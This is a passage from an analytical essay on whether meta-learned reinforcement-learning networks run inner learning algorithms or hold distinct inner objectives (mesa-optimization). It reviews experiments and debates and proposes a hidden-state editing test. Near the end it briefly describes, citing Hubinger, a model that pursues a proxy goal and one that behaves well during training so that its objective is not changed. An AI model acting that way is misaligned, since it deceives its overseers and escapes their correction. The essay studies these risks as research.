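Wang, Chandra and Zhang asked why training settles on these weights. They proved that the average change the outer loop makes to the temporal-difference weights shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows, so training that reached these weights would tend to stay there. The proof covers a restricted set of weights and doesn't show that training reaches the temporal-difference weights. It also doesn't single out temporal-difference learning, because the outer loop would have nothing to correct in any network that predicted every value correctly.

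Their experiments are more informative. They trained 30-layer transformers on 20,000 tasks with each of two outer loops. One used temporal-difference errors, and the other used Monte Carlo returns, the discounted rewards that actually followed each state. Both produced the temporal-difference weights. The Monte Carlo result shows that the inner loop need not copy the outer loop's algorithm.

The two 2026 papers prove similar results about their own constructions and report supporting experiments. Xie, Chandra and colleagues trained all the weights on 5,000 tasks and found the predicted pattern in the average over ten runs. The softmax experiment by Xie, Chen and colleagues is weaker evidence, because they fixed some weights in advance to stop the network overwriting its features or rewards, and they show the weights from the moment in training when they best matched the construction.

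In all four papers, the input presents the states, their features and the rewards already separated, so the network does not have to separate them itself. In the linear-attention papers, each token also pairs a state with its discounted successor, which is the pairing needed to compute a temporal-difference error. The transformers in these experiments never choose an action. The papers therefore show that training can find a learning rule under favourable conditions, but they leave open whether networks that learned to act use one.

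### A trained transformer with a different solution

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, analysed a transformer that chooses actions. It had three layers, with 512 numbers per token. Its context recorded another agent's partly random walk through a new environment, and it had to give the best action from a queried state. One family of tasks used five-by-five grids with a reward in an unknown square. The other used tree-shaped mazes, and the test maze had 127 states. Every state appeared as a vector of ten random numbers that the network had never seen before. The outer loop used supervised learning to train the network to output the optimal action, and did not maximise return.

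The network learned new environments quickly. In the grids, it often went straight to the reward after a single example in its context, and it took shortcuts in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for a chance policy. Q-learning agents trained on the same records did worse. In the mazes, they did poorly from states visited only after the last reward in the record, because no later reward passed value back to those states. The transformer handled these states better, probably because it had learned which actions undo each other.

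Fang and Rajan then looked for signs of familiar algorithms. A network that learned values should encode how good each state is, so they fitted linear decoders of value to the query token. In the grids, the decoders were accurate, but they did better when value was defined by straight-line distance to the goal than by the number of moves needed, which suggests that they were picking up position. In the mazes, the decoders worked only within two or three steps of the reward, so the decoded values could not guide the agent from further away.

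A network that plans a route when it has to act should need information about the states along the way. The researchers estimated how much each memory token contributed to the decision. Tokens near the queried state or near the goal contributed a lot, while those in between contributed little. The network still chose correctly when the researchers blocked the query's access to the intermediate tokens.

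Further decoding and attention blocking suggested that, in the grids, the network instead computed the angle to the goal and moved in that direction. Its second layer encoded both this angle and the agent's position, and blocking attention to tokens near the agent or the goal impaired its choices only when done in that layer. Each memory token began as a record of one transition, and by the second layer it encoded the positions of that transition's states and their angles to the goal.

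In the mazes, the network could use a different shortcut, which was to move back towards the root by default. Only six of the 127 states call for a move down to a left or right branch, and these lie on the path from the root to the reward. The network had stored this path in its memory before it received the query. A decoder could tell from a memory token whether its transition lay on the path, and in the last layer the query needed access only to tokens that involved its own state. The network's choices on the path stayed correct if those tokens were marked as part of the path, and got worse if they were not.

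Fang and Rajan conclude that this strategy is neither standard model-free nor standard model-based learning. The tests rule out a search along the route at the moment of choice, and they make a long-range value estimate unlikely, unless it is in a form that a linear decoder misses. But the marks seem to spread through the maze outwards from the reward, which resembles planning backwards from a goal in advance. A mark meaning "on the path to reward" also provides some of the information that a value would. It is therefore fair to call the strategy non-standard, though it has more in common with the textbook methods than that term implies.

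The grids all had the same layout, which may explain why this network learned to use geometry while the others learned to use temporal-difference learning. Once the weights contain the layout, the network needs only its own location and the goal's. Wang, Blaser and colleagues found that their learning rule disappeared under a similar condition, when transitions never varied. The comparison is loose because the studies also differ in their training targets and required outputs.

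Recurrent networks can't go back and annotate a separate record of each past event. But a hidden state can hold conclusions, such as "the reward is up and to the left", as well as evidence. A researcher who looks only for beliefs, values and errors could miss such a conclusion, even if it determined the network's choice.

### Very small recurrent networks

A recurrent network's learning rule is easiest to see when the network has very few units. Ji-An and colleagues found that networks of only one to four units, fitted to the behaviour of animals and people, often outperformed classical cognitive models.

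These networks are trained to reproduce another agent's choices, whereas recurrent meta-learners are trained to maximise return. For example, an animal in the two-armed problem may tend to repeat its last choice whether or not that choice was rewarded. The habit reduces the animal's reward, and training for return would remove it, but a network fitted to the animal's choices must learn the habit to predict them well. If the fitted network follows a delta rule, that is evidence about the animal, but it doesn't show that training for return produces delta rules.

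Researchers can also fit a tiny network to the choices of a larger meta-learner. The tiny network compactly describes the larger network's behaviour, but the larger network may produce that behaviour by other means. To show that both follow the same rule, researchers would have to match their hidden states using the state-machine tests described earlier.

*Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025) trained recurrent networks to perform a task that people had also done. Without extra constraints, the networks adopted an optimal strategy that differed substantially from human behaviour. A processing bottleneck moved them towards a hierarchical strategy, and limits on working memory changed how much they relied on counterfactuals. The network with all the constraints inferred from people matched human behaviour best. The study suggests that these strategies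 may be regions of a continuum rather than separate algorithms. If the same holds for recurrent meta-learners, some of them may follow a rule that falls between temporal-difference learning and Bayesian inference.

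## Whether the signals show a distinct inner objective

A network can find the better arm by counting payouts, by updating a belief or by correcting a value estimate. None of these procedures settles whether the network also contains a criterion for what counts as better. A recurrent meta-learner could fit any of three descriptions:

- **Amortized policy.** The hidden state summarises the evidence and the weights map each summary to an action. Nothing in the network scores one option against another.
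- **Inner learner that pursues return.** The network represents the return it expects, and uses this to evaluate and improve its behaviour.
- **Inner learner that pursues something else.** The network evaluates its behaviour by a different criterion, which happens to go with high return in the training tasks.

Suppose a lamp in the two-armed problem lights whenever an arm pays. An amortized policy could keep the tally and pull whichever arm leads. A learner that pursues return could estimate each arm's payout and pull the arm with the higher estimate. A learner that pursues something else could estimate how often each arm lights the lamp and pull the one that lights it more often. As long as the lamp matches the payouts, all three pull the same arm every time.

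Designers sometimes build in a separate inner criterion, so they know it exists. In *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments* (2024), the outer loop learns an extra reward signal for the inner loop to train on, because the real rewards are too rare to guide exploration well. In a recurrent meta-learner, any such criterion would have to arise in the activations without being designed.

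### What counts as an optimizer

The usual term for a trained model that pursues an objective of its own is "mesa-optimizer", which Evan Hubinger and four colleagues introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger explains that a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible actions, plans or policies and selects among them by some objective. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that does this, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it selects by. Hubinger distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what an observer would say the model seems to be trying to achieve.

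The definition depends on how a system chooses its actions, so one system can be a mesa-optimizer while another that always acts the same way is not. For example, a table that gives an action for every combination of payouts and misses on each arm would need 4,421,275 rows for episodes of 100 pulls. An agent that kept the four counts and looked up each action in the table could match the Bayes-optimal policy exactly, but it would not be a mesa-optimizer, because it would not compare alternatives when it acts. Any search for the best actions would have happened when the table was filled in, before the agent's first pull.

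Thompson sampling is harder to classify. It draws one possible task at random from the belief, then takes the action that would be best in that task. With 50 arms, the natural program draws a payout probability for each arm and picks the arm with the largest, so it searches through 50 options by an explicit criterion. With the two linked arms, a program can produce the right choices without comparing the arms, by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and pulling left if the number is below the believed probability that left is better.

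Thompson sampling's criterion also differs slightly from the return. At a belief of 0.8, it pulls the right arm a fifth of the time, for an expected 0.61 from the next pull, compared with 0.68 from always pulling left. Under the definition, the 50-arm program is a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs from expected return, though this is not really the kind of case people worry about.

A network that runs temporal-difference learning on its reward input is a third awkward case. The transformers described earlier improve their value estimates from layer to layer but never choose an action, so they don't search through options. If a network kept such an estimate for each arm and pulled the arm with the highest estimate, it would meet the definition, provided picking the larger of two numbers counts as a search.

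Hubinger doesn't claim that many existing systems qualify. He guesses that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, relied mostly on heuristics and had no very coherent internal objective, even though it plainly behaved as if it wanted to win. He names RL² as the closest existing work to what he has in mind, but adds that researchers can't see inside such a network well enough to tell whether it is searching.

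For recurrent meta-learners, the amount of search seems less important than the criterion the network uses to compare options. If a network has an inner objective, part of its activations represents that objective, and changing that part should change what the network works towards without changing its beliefs about the task. A lookup table fails this test, but a network that ranks two arms by estimated payout could pass it.

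### From decoded signals to an objective

The case for a distinct inner objective needs five premises:

1. The hidden state carries task beliefs, value estimates and prediction errors.
2. The policy uses them.
3. Their updates amount to a learning algorithm.
4. That algorithm has an objective.
5. The objective differs from the outer return.

The evidence for the first premise is strong for beliefs. Linear decoders can recover them from hidden states, which come to hold more relevant belief information over training. Untrained networks often pass the same decoding tests, which weakens this evidence. However, a network that acts optimally must separate histories that call for different actions later, so it has to carry much of the belief in some form. For values, a shared value head often guarantees that decoding will succeed, and for errors, a probe may just be combining the last reward with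 the current value estimate.

It is less certain whether the policy uses these signals. Kuo and colleagues found that, in one task, a policy given states built from the ideal agent's belief could earn nearly its usual return. Wang and colleagues changed a network's learning rate by suppressing two units that tracked volatility. There is no comparable result for value estimates or prediction errors in a recurrent meta-learner. A value estimate might affect choices through later hidden states, but nobody has shown that it does.

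So the argument has to rely on beliefs, the signals that give the least evidence of an objective. An agent whose objective was to minimize payouts would keep the same tally as one that maximized them, and would form the same belief about which arm paid out more often, but it would pull the other arm.

### The dispute over emergent learning algorithms

The claim that these updates form a learning algorithm led to a dispute among AI safety researchers in 2020. Matt Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, had said in an interview that his group started with one learning algorithm and found that a second had emerged from it. He said this happens in any system that has a memory, has its weights trained by reinforcement learning, and is given a series of related tasks.

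Some readers took this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. They were struck that the network kept improving with its weights frozen, and that its effective learning rate differed greatly from the one used in training. They reasoned that if a simple network could develop an unplanned second learner, a more capable one might develop a learner with unwanted aims.

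The main reply was that these results are unsurprising once you work out the best policy. In a bandit, the agent can't see which arm is better, so any good policy must depend on past payouts, just as any good policy for the video game Pong must depend on where the ball is. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies for simple problems, so we should expect a trained network to explore and then settle on the better arm, whatever its internal mechanism. Observing this behavior is therefore almost no evidence that the weights encode a search.

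This reply is right about the behaviour, because all three descriptions predict it. It is a little unfair to the 2018 paper, which also examined hidden units. Those units encoded past choices, rewards, values and volatility, but an amortized policy could encode all of these too.

Defenders of the original reading argued, among other things, that Wang and colleagues had tested their network on the two-step task, which is meant to detect planning, and had found a model-based pattern, which suggests search. This was reasonable, but the network could have produced that pattern by tracking which state was currently better, and Ji-An and Mattar's later analysis favours that explanation.

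Another answer appealed to the mazes of Duan and colleagues, on the grounds that it is hard to imagine a network finding a target quickly in an unfamiliar maze without searching for it. But an agent can search a maze by walking around it and remembering what it has seen, without comparing routes internally. The shorter paths on the second run show memory of the first without showing which kind of search the network was doing.

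Another argument was that if the prefrontal cortex is a meta-learner of this type, and people use it to search through plans, larger artificial networks might come to do the same. The argument depends on Wang and colleagues' theory of the brain being correct, and the results of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' dopamine experiments fit parts of it poorly. Even if the theory is correct, the argument supports a prediction about larger systems more than a conclusion about a network with 48 units.

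The two sides ended up agreeing more than the tone of their dispute suggested. The leading critic of the original reading accepted that one can describe the network both as conditioning on its observations and as having learned a learning algorithm. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a later paper that Botvinick and Wang co-wrote, combines the two descriptions by treating meta-learning as a way to construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. The two sides disagreed about what follows from describing the network as having learned a learning algorithm.

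Part of the difficulty is that "learning" covers a range of cases. A weather predictor gives a higher chance of rain tomorrow if it rained today, because rain tends to last in its training data. Few people would call that learning. But if the patterns vary, so that rain alternates with sun in some periods and comes in long runs in others, the predictor has to work out which pattern currently holds. With enough variety, its fixed mapping from past weather to forecasts will do much of what a general learning algorithm does, and there is no obvious point at which one turns into the other.

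Where a network falls in this range depends on its tasks. Lange and Sprekeler used mathematical analysis and memory-based meta-learning to study when learning within a lifetime is better than hard-coding a behaviour. They found that meta-training produces either a learning algorithm or a fixed heuristic, depending on how uncertain the environment is, how complex the task is and how long the agent lives.

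For example, an agent might choose between two arms. The first always gives a reward of 0.6. The second gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with equal probability. If the episode lasts one pull, the agent should choose the first arm, because the second is worth only 0.5 on average. If it lasts two pulls, the agent should try the second arm first and stay with it only if it gives a reward. This earns 1.3 on average, compared with 1.2 for choosing the first arm twice. The extra pull changes the best behavior from a fixed habit to something that looks like exploration followed by learning, but the agent's objective, if it has one, is the same in both cases.

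The premise that the updates form a learning algorithm is true in a broad sense, because the definition used by Beck and colleagues includes any policy that depends on its history. But that definition also includes the lookup table, so the premise gives little support to the next one.

### Does the learning algorithm have an objective?

A learning algorithm need not work by improving a score. Bayes' rule, for example, specifies how evidence changes a belief, whatever the belief is used for. Even temporal-difference learning arrives at accurate values without following the slope of any single score. Suppose state A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to A. Raising the value of B raises the next correction to A, because A's target includes B's value, but raising the value of A has no effect on the next correction to B. If the corrections were the slope of a single score, these two effects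 would have to be equal.

The best evidence for an objective comes from tasks that a table or a simple count could not solve. In the pondering task of Wang and colleagues, the network did well on reward arrangements it had never seen, so it must have worked out a good route from the rewards it was shown. Some activations in such a network may well score possible routes.

There are also general reasons to expect this as tasks get harder. On AXRP, Hubinger argues that search generalises well and can compress a very complex policy into a simple procedure, which training may favour. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* describes RL² as an agent learning to run another reinforcement learning algorithm in its activations. It argues that this is more common than people think, and that learned planning will probably emerge as such systems grow.

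For the two-armed bandits that supply most of the evidence, simplicity counts against an inner objective. The table with 4.4 million rows compresses into a far smaller rule, "follow the tally", which involves no search. Simplicity supports an inner objective only where evaluating options is the simplest way to choose well, which may be true of the pondering task.

### Flipping the sign of the reward input

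A recurrent meta-learner receives its last reward as an input and acts so as to receive more reward. A thought experiment shows why this does not establish that the reward input is the network's goal.

Suppose the researchers flip the sign of the reward input throughout training, so that the network sees −1 after every payout and 0 after every miss. The outer loop still uses the real rewards to change the weights. The reward enters the hidden state through a set of input weights $W_r$, and

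$$(-W_r)(-r_t) = W_r\, r_t$$

Every network trained in the ordinary way therefore has a twin that differs only in the sign of those input weights. In the flipped version, the twin has exactly the same hidden states and choices as the original has in the unflipped version.

Training would also be just as likely to produce the twin. The initial weights usually come from a distribution symmetric around zero, so each starting point is as likely as its mirror image. The gradient for $W_r$ changes sign along with the input, so two training runs that start as mirror images and use the same random draws remain mirror images at every step.

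The twin collects as many −1s as it can. For both networks, it is simpler to describe the reward input as information about whether the arm gave a reward, which the network has learned to use. If the number on that input were the goal, the ordinary network would be maximising it and the twin minimising it, even though their internal activity is the same.

The reward that the outer loop maximises is distinct from the reward that the network receives as input, even when they are the same number. If a separate signal indicated at the start of each episode which arm was better, the outer loop would train the network to follow that signal, and the policy would earn a high return without using its past rewards.

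The network may still have an objective. Both twins might compute an expected payout internally and choose the arm that raises it, with one of them flipping the sign of the payouts it reads. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asks Hubinger about a badly written maze program that stores the length of a path in a variable called "my_utility", then passes it to a function called "my_maximizer" that actually finds the minimum. Hubinger answers that the program's real objective is to find the shortest path, despite the names. Likewise, the role of a unit or direction that a researcher has labelled "reward" or "value" depends on what the rest of the network does with it.

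Changing the input only after training doesn't show whether the network has a distinct inner objective either. If researchers freeze an ordinary trained network, then send it a 1 after each miss and a 0 after each payout, it will settle on the worse arm and collect about 21 payouts in 100 pulls instead of 79. It could be pursuing 1s, or it could be pursuing payouts and have been misled about which arm is better. Interfering with the reward can't distinguish these explanations, because in a bandit the reward is both the evidence about the arms and what the network is trained to maximize.

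### When training changes what an agent seems to want

An inner objective that differs from the outer return should show up as preferences that the return doesn't explain. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) produced agents with such preferences by changing only what the agents experienced in training.

A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral about risk, meaning that it cares about the average return and not about how much the return varies. To train agents that were sensitive to risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues rigged the training environment. If an action would normally lead to outcome $o$ with probability $T(o \mid a)$, they changed the probability to

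$$\rho(o \mid a) = \frac{T(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta \hat V(o)}}{Z}$$

where $\hat V(o)$ is the agent's own current estimate of how good that outcome is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. When $\beta$ is negative, bad outcomes become more likely than they should be, so the environment seems to anticipate what the agent wants and work against it. When $\beta$ is positive, the agent has unnaturally good luck. For small $\beta$, the value it learns for an action is roughly the ordinary expected value plus $\beta$ times the variance.

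The agents, recurrent networks with LSTM memories, chose between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles gave a reward of 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. In the tests, one urn held only white marbles and the other could hold any mixture. With $\beta$ at −1, the agents mostly chose the white urn. As $\beta$ rose, they chose the mixed urn more often, especially when its rewards varied a lot. The same happened when the agents couldn't see the contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws.

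The cautious agents' training suggests that they learned to maximise expected return in a rigged environment, although their test behaviour alone might look like an objective of their own, something like "maximise reward but avoid variance". Take an urn with five green and five red marbles. If the agent values each marble at its payoff and $\beta$ is −1, the rigged environment produces green only 12 per cent of the time, and the urn is worth −0.76 on average. An agent that maximised expected return there would refuse it. With the formula applied in full, a mixed urn would be worth taking only if it had more than seven green marbles for every red one.

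The agents may therefore have been risk-neutral, like any other return-maximising agent, and only pessimistic about the odds. Choices alone can't distinguish an agent that expects 12 per cent green and cares only about the average from one that expects 50 per cent green and dislikes variance. Researchers could look for the difference in the hidden state by checking whether the network's predictions of the next marble match the rigged odds or the real ones.

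A second experiment concerned ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained 20 separate agents on urns without blue or yellow marbles. They then trained another policy that chose using the average and spread of those agents' value estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never seen and so valued differently. The tests replaced blue with yellow, which was new to the policy as well.

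The policy trained with blue marbles as bad avoided urns with yellow ones, while the policy trained with blue as good sought them out. The two policies had the same design and differed only in the payoff for blue, yet they responded to the unknown in opposite ways. Again, explaining this does not require a represented dislike of ambiguity, because disagreement had been a sign of losses when blue was bad and of gains when blue was good.

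These results support the claim that an agent can carry a stable and unusual preference into new situations without containing a criterion that differs from the return it was trained on. The preference comes from the training distribution, just as a network trained on linked arms continues to treat arms as linked. The results don't rule out inner objectives.

The premise that an inner objective differs from the outer return is also ambiguous. The cautious agents failed to maximise expected return in the tests, but they came close to maximising it in their training environment. Training never specified a payoff for yellow marbles, so there was no correct attitude for the agents to depart from. A real conflict requires a network that can identify which option will bring more reward but works towards something else.

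Ordinary training failures can look like preferences too. Even with $\beta$ at 0, Grau-Moya and colleagues' agents were not perfectly neutral about risk, and they suspect the training algorithm was the cause. Early in training, a network that couldn't use the information it gained from exploring may have learned to avoid exploring, because it only reduced its reward. The network would then seem to dislike uncertainty, when in fact the outer loop had got stuck.

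Training might still produce a separate criterion, because real rewards can be rare and a network that scored its own progress by a more frequent signal could adapt faster within an episode. The designers of learned intrinsic rewards rely on this. An inner objective could plausibly arise this way in long tasks with sparse rewards, but this is unlikely in bandits, where the reward arrives after every pull.

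### Why behaviour in training can't decide

The three networks in the lamp problem give the same action for every history that can occur in training. Any record of their behaviour in training is therefore equally probable under all three descriptions, and collecting more training episodes doesn't help distinguish them. They also earn the same return, so which one the outer loop produces depends on which is easiest for training to reach.

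On AXRP, Hubinger illustrates this with a model that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. The model is then given larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that learned to reach exits and one that learned to reach arrows behave identically in the small mazes but go to different places in the larger ones. The worrying case is a model that is still very good at solving mazes but uses that skill to reach the arrow instead of the exit. Hubinger also describes an extreme version, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its objective.

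New situations provide evidence about inner objectives, but that evidence is hard to interpret in a meta-learner. If the lamp stops predicting payouts and the network still follows the lamp, its objective may be to make the lamp light. It may instead be using the lamp as evidence about payouts, because the lamp predicted them in training. An amortized policy that counted lamp flashes would behave the same way without having an inner objective.

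### An experiment on hidden states

A better test would separate what the network predicts from what it pursues. None of the experiments described earlier does this, but a researcher could use their methods to build such a test.

Two levers dispense tokens. One lever gives a red token 80 per cent of the time and a blue one otherwise, the other does the reverse, and a coin toss decides which is which. At the start of each episode, a display gives the worth of each colour and how brightly its tokens shine. Before the last pull, the network can sometimes take a grey token instead, whose worth and brightness it also sees. The network trains on two kinds of episode:

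- In acting episodes, the network chooses, and the outer loop maximises the total worth of its tokens. Brightness always equals worth.
- In watching episodes, the program pulls the levers, and the network only has to predict the worth and the brightness of the next token from each lever. Here the two vary independently, so it must learn to predict them separately.

The researcher then freezes the weights, checks that the predictions are accurate, and lets the network act in episodes where brightness and worth disagree. Suppose red tokens are worth 1 and have a brightness of 3, while blue tokens are worth 3 and have a brightness of 1. The evidence so far favours left as the red lever by 2, which gives a belief of 0.94. Before the last pull, the options are:

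| Option | Expected worth | Expected brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever | 1.47 | 2.53 |
| Right lever | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| Grey token | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A network that pursues return should pull right, and one that pursues brightness should pull left. The second network can't be misjudging the levers' worth, because it predicts that the right lever is worth more. But an amortized policy might pull either lever, depending on which numbers on the display its learned mapping uses, so the experimenter has to follow the choice with an edit to the hidden state.

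The edit lowers the predicted worth of the right lever by 0.6, from 2.53 to 1.93, and leaves the other predictions and the belief alone. If the network evaluates its options by worth, it should now take the grey token when there is one, because 2 is more than 1.93. When there is no grey token it should go on pulling right, because 1.93 is still more than 1.47. An edit that simply weakened the tendency to pull right would not respect both thresholds. The researcher then makes the corresponding edit to the predicted brightness of the left lever. The three descriptions predict different results:

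| Description | Choice before any edit | Lowering the predicted worth of right | Lowering the predicted brightness of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized policy | Either lever or the grey token | No consistent change at the predicted thresholds | No consistent change at the predicted thresholds |
| Inner learner that pursues return | Right | Takes grey if offered, otherwise stays with right | No change |
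| Inner learner that pursues brightness | Left | No change | Takes grey if offered, otherwise stays with left |

The watching episodes train the network to make the predictions, so finding them in the hidden state would not be evidence of a distinct inner objective. Only the effects of the edits can provide that evidence. Repeating the edits with many sizes, offers and beliefs would show whether one quantity governs all the choices, and edits of the same length in random directions would serve as a control. The researcher should also train many networks from different starting weights, because the outer loop might produce an amortized policy in one run and an inner learner in another.

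A failed edit would be hard to interpret, as with any intervention on a hidden state. Replacing the prediction with one from a real episode in which the lever was worth 1.93 would at least keep the edited state closer to those the network normally produces.

The watching episodes are the main compromise. They give the network predictions that training on return alone might not have produced, so a positive result would show that a policy can adopt such a prediction as its criterion, not that ordinary recurrent meta-learners do. Leaving them out would make the test more realistic, but the researcher would then have to determine from the hidden state alone whether the network could distinguish worth from brightness. The experiment also tests only the one alternative criterion the researcher included. A network that ignored brightness might still be pursuing something else that correlated with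 worth in training, and testing each further candidate would require its own set of episodes in which that candidate differs from worth.
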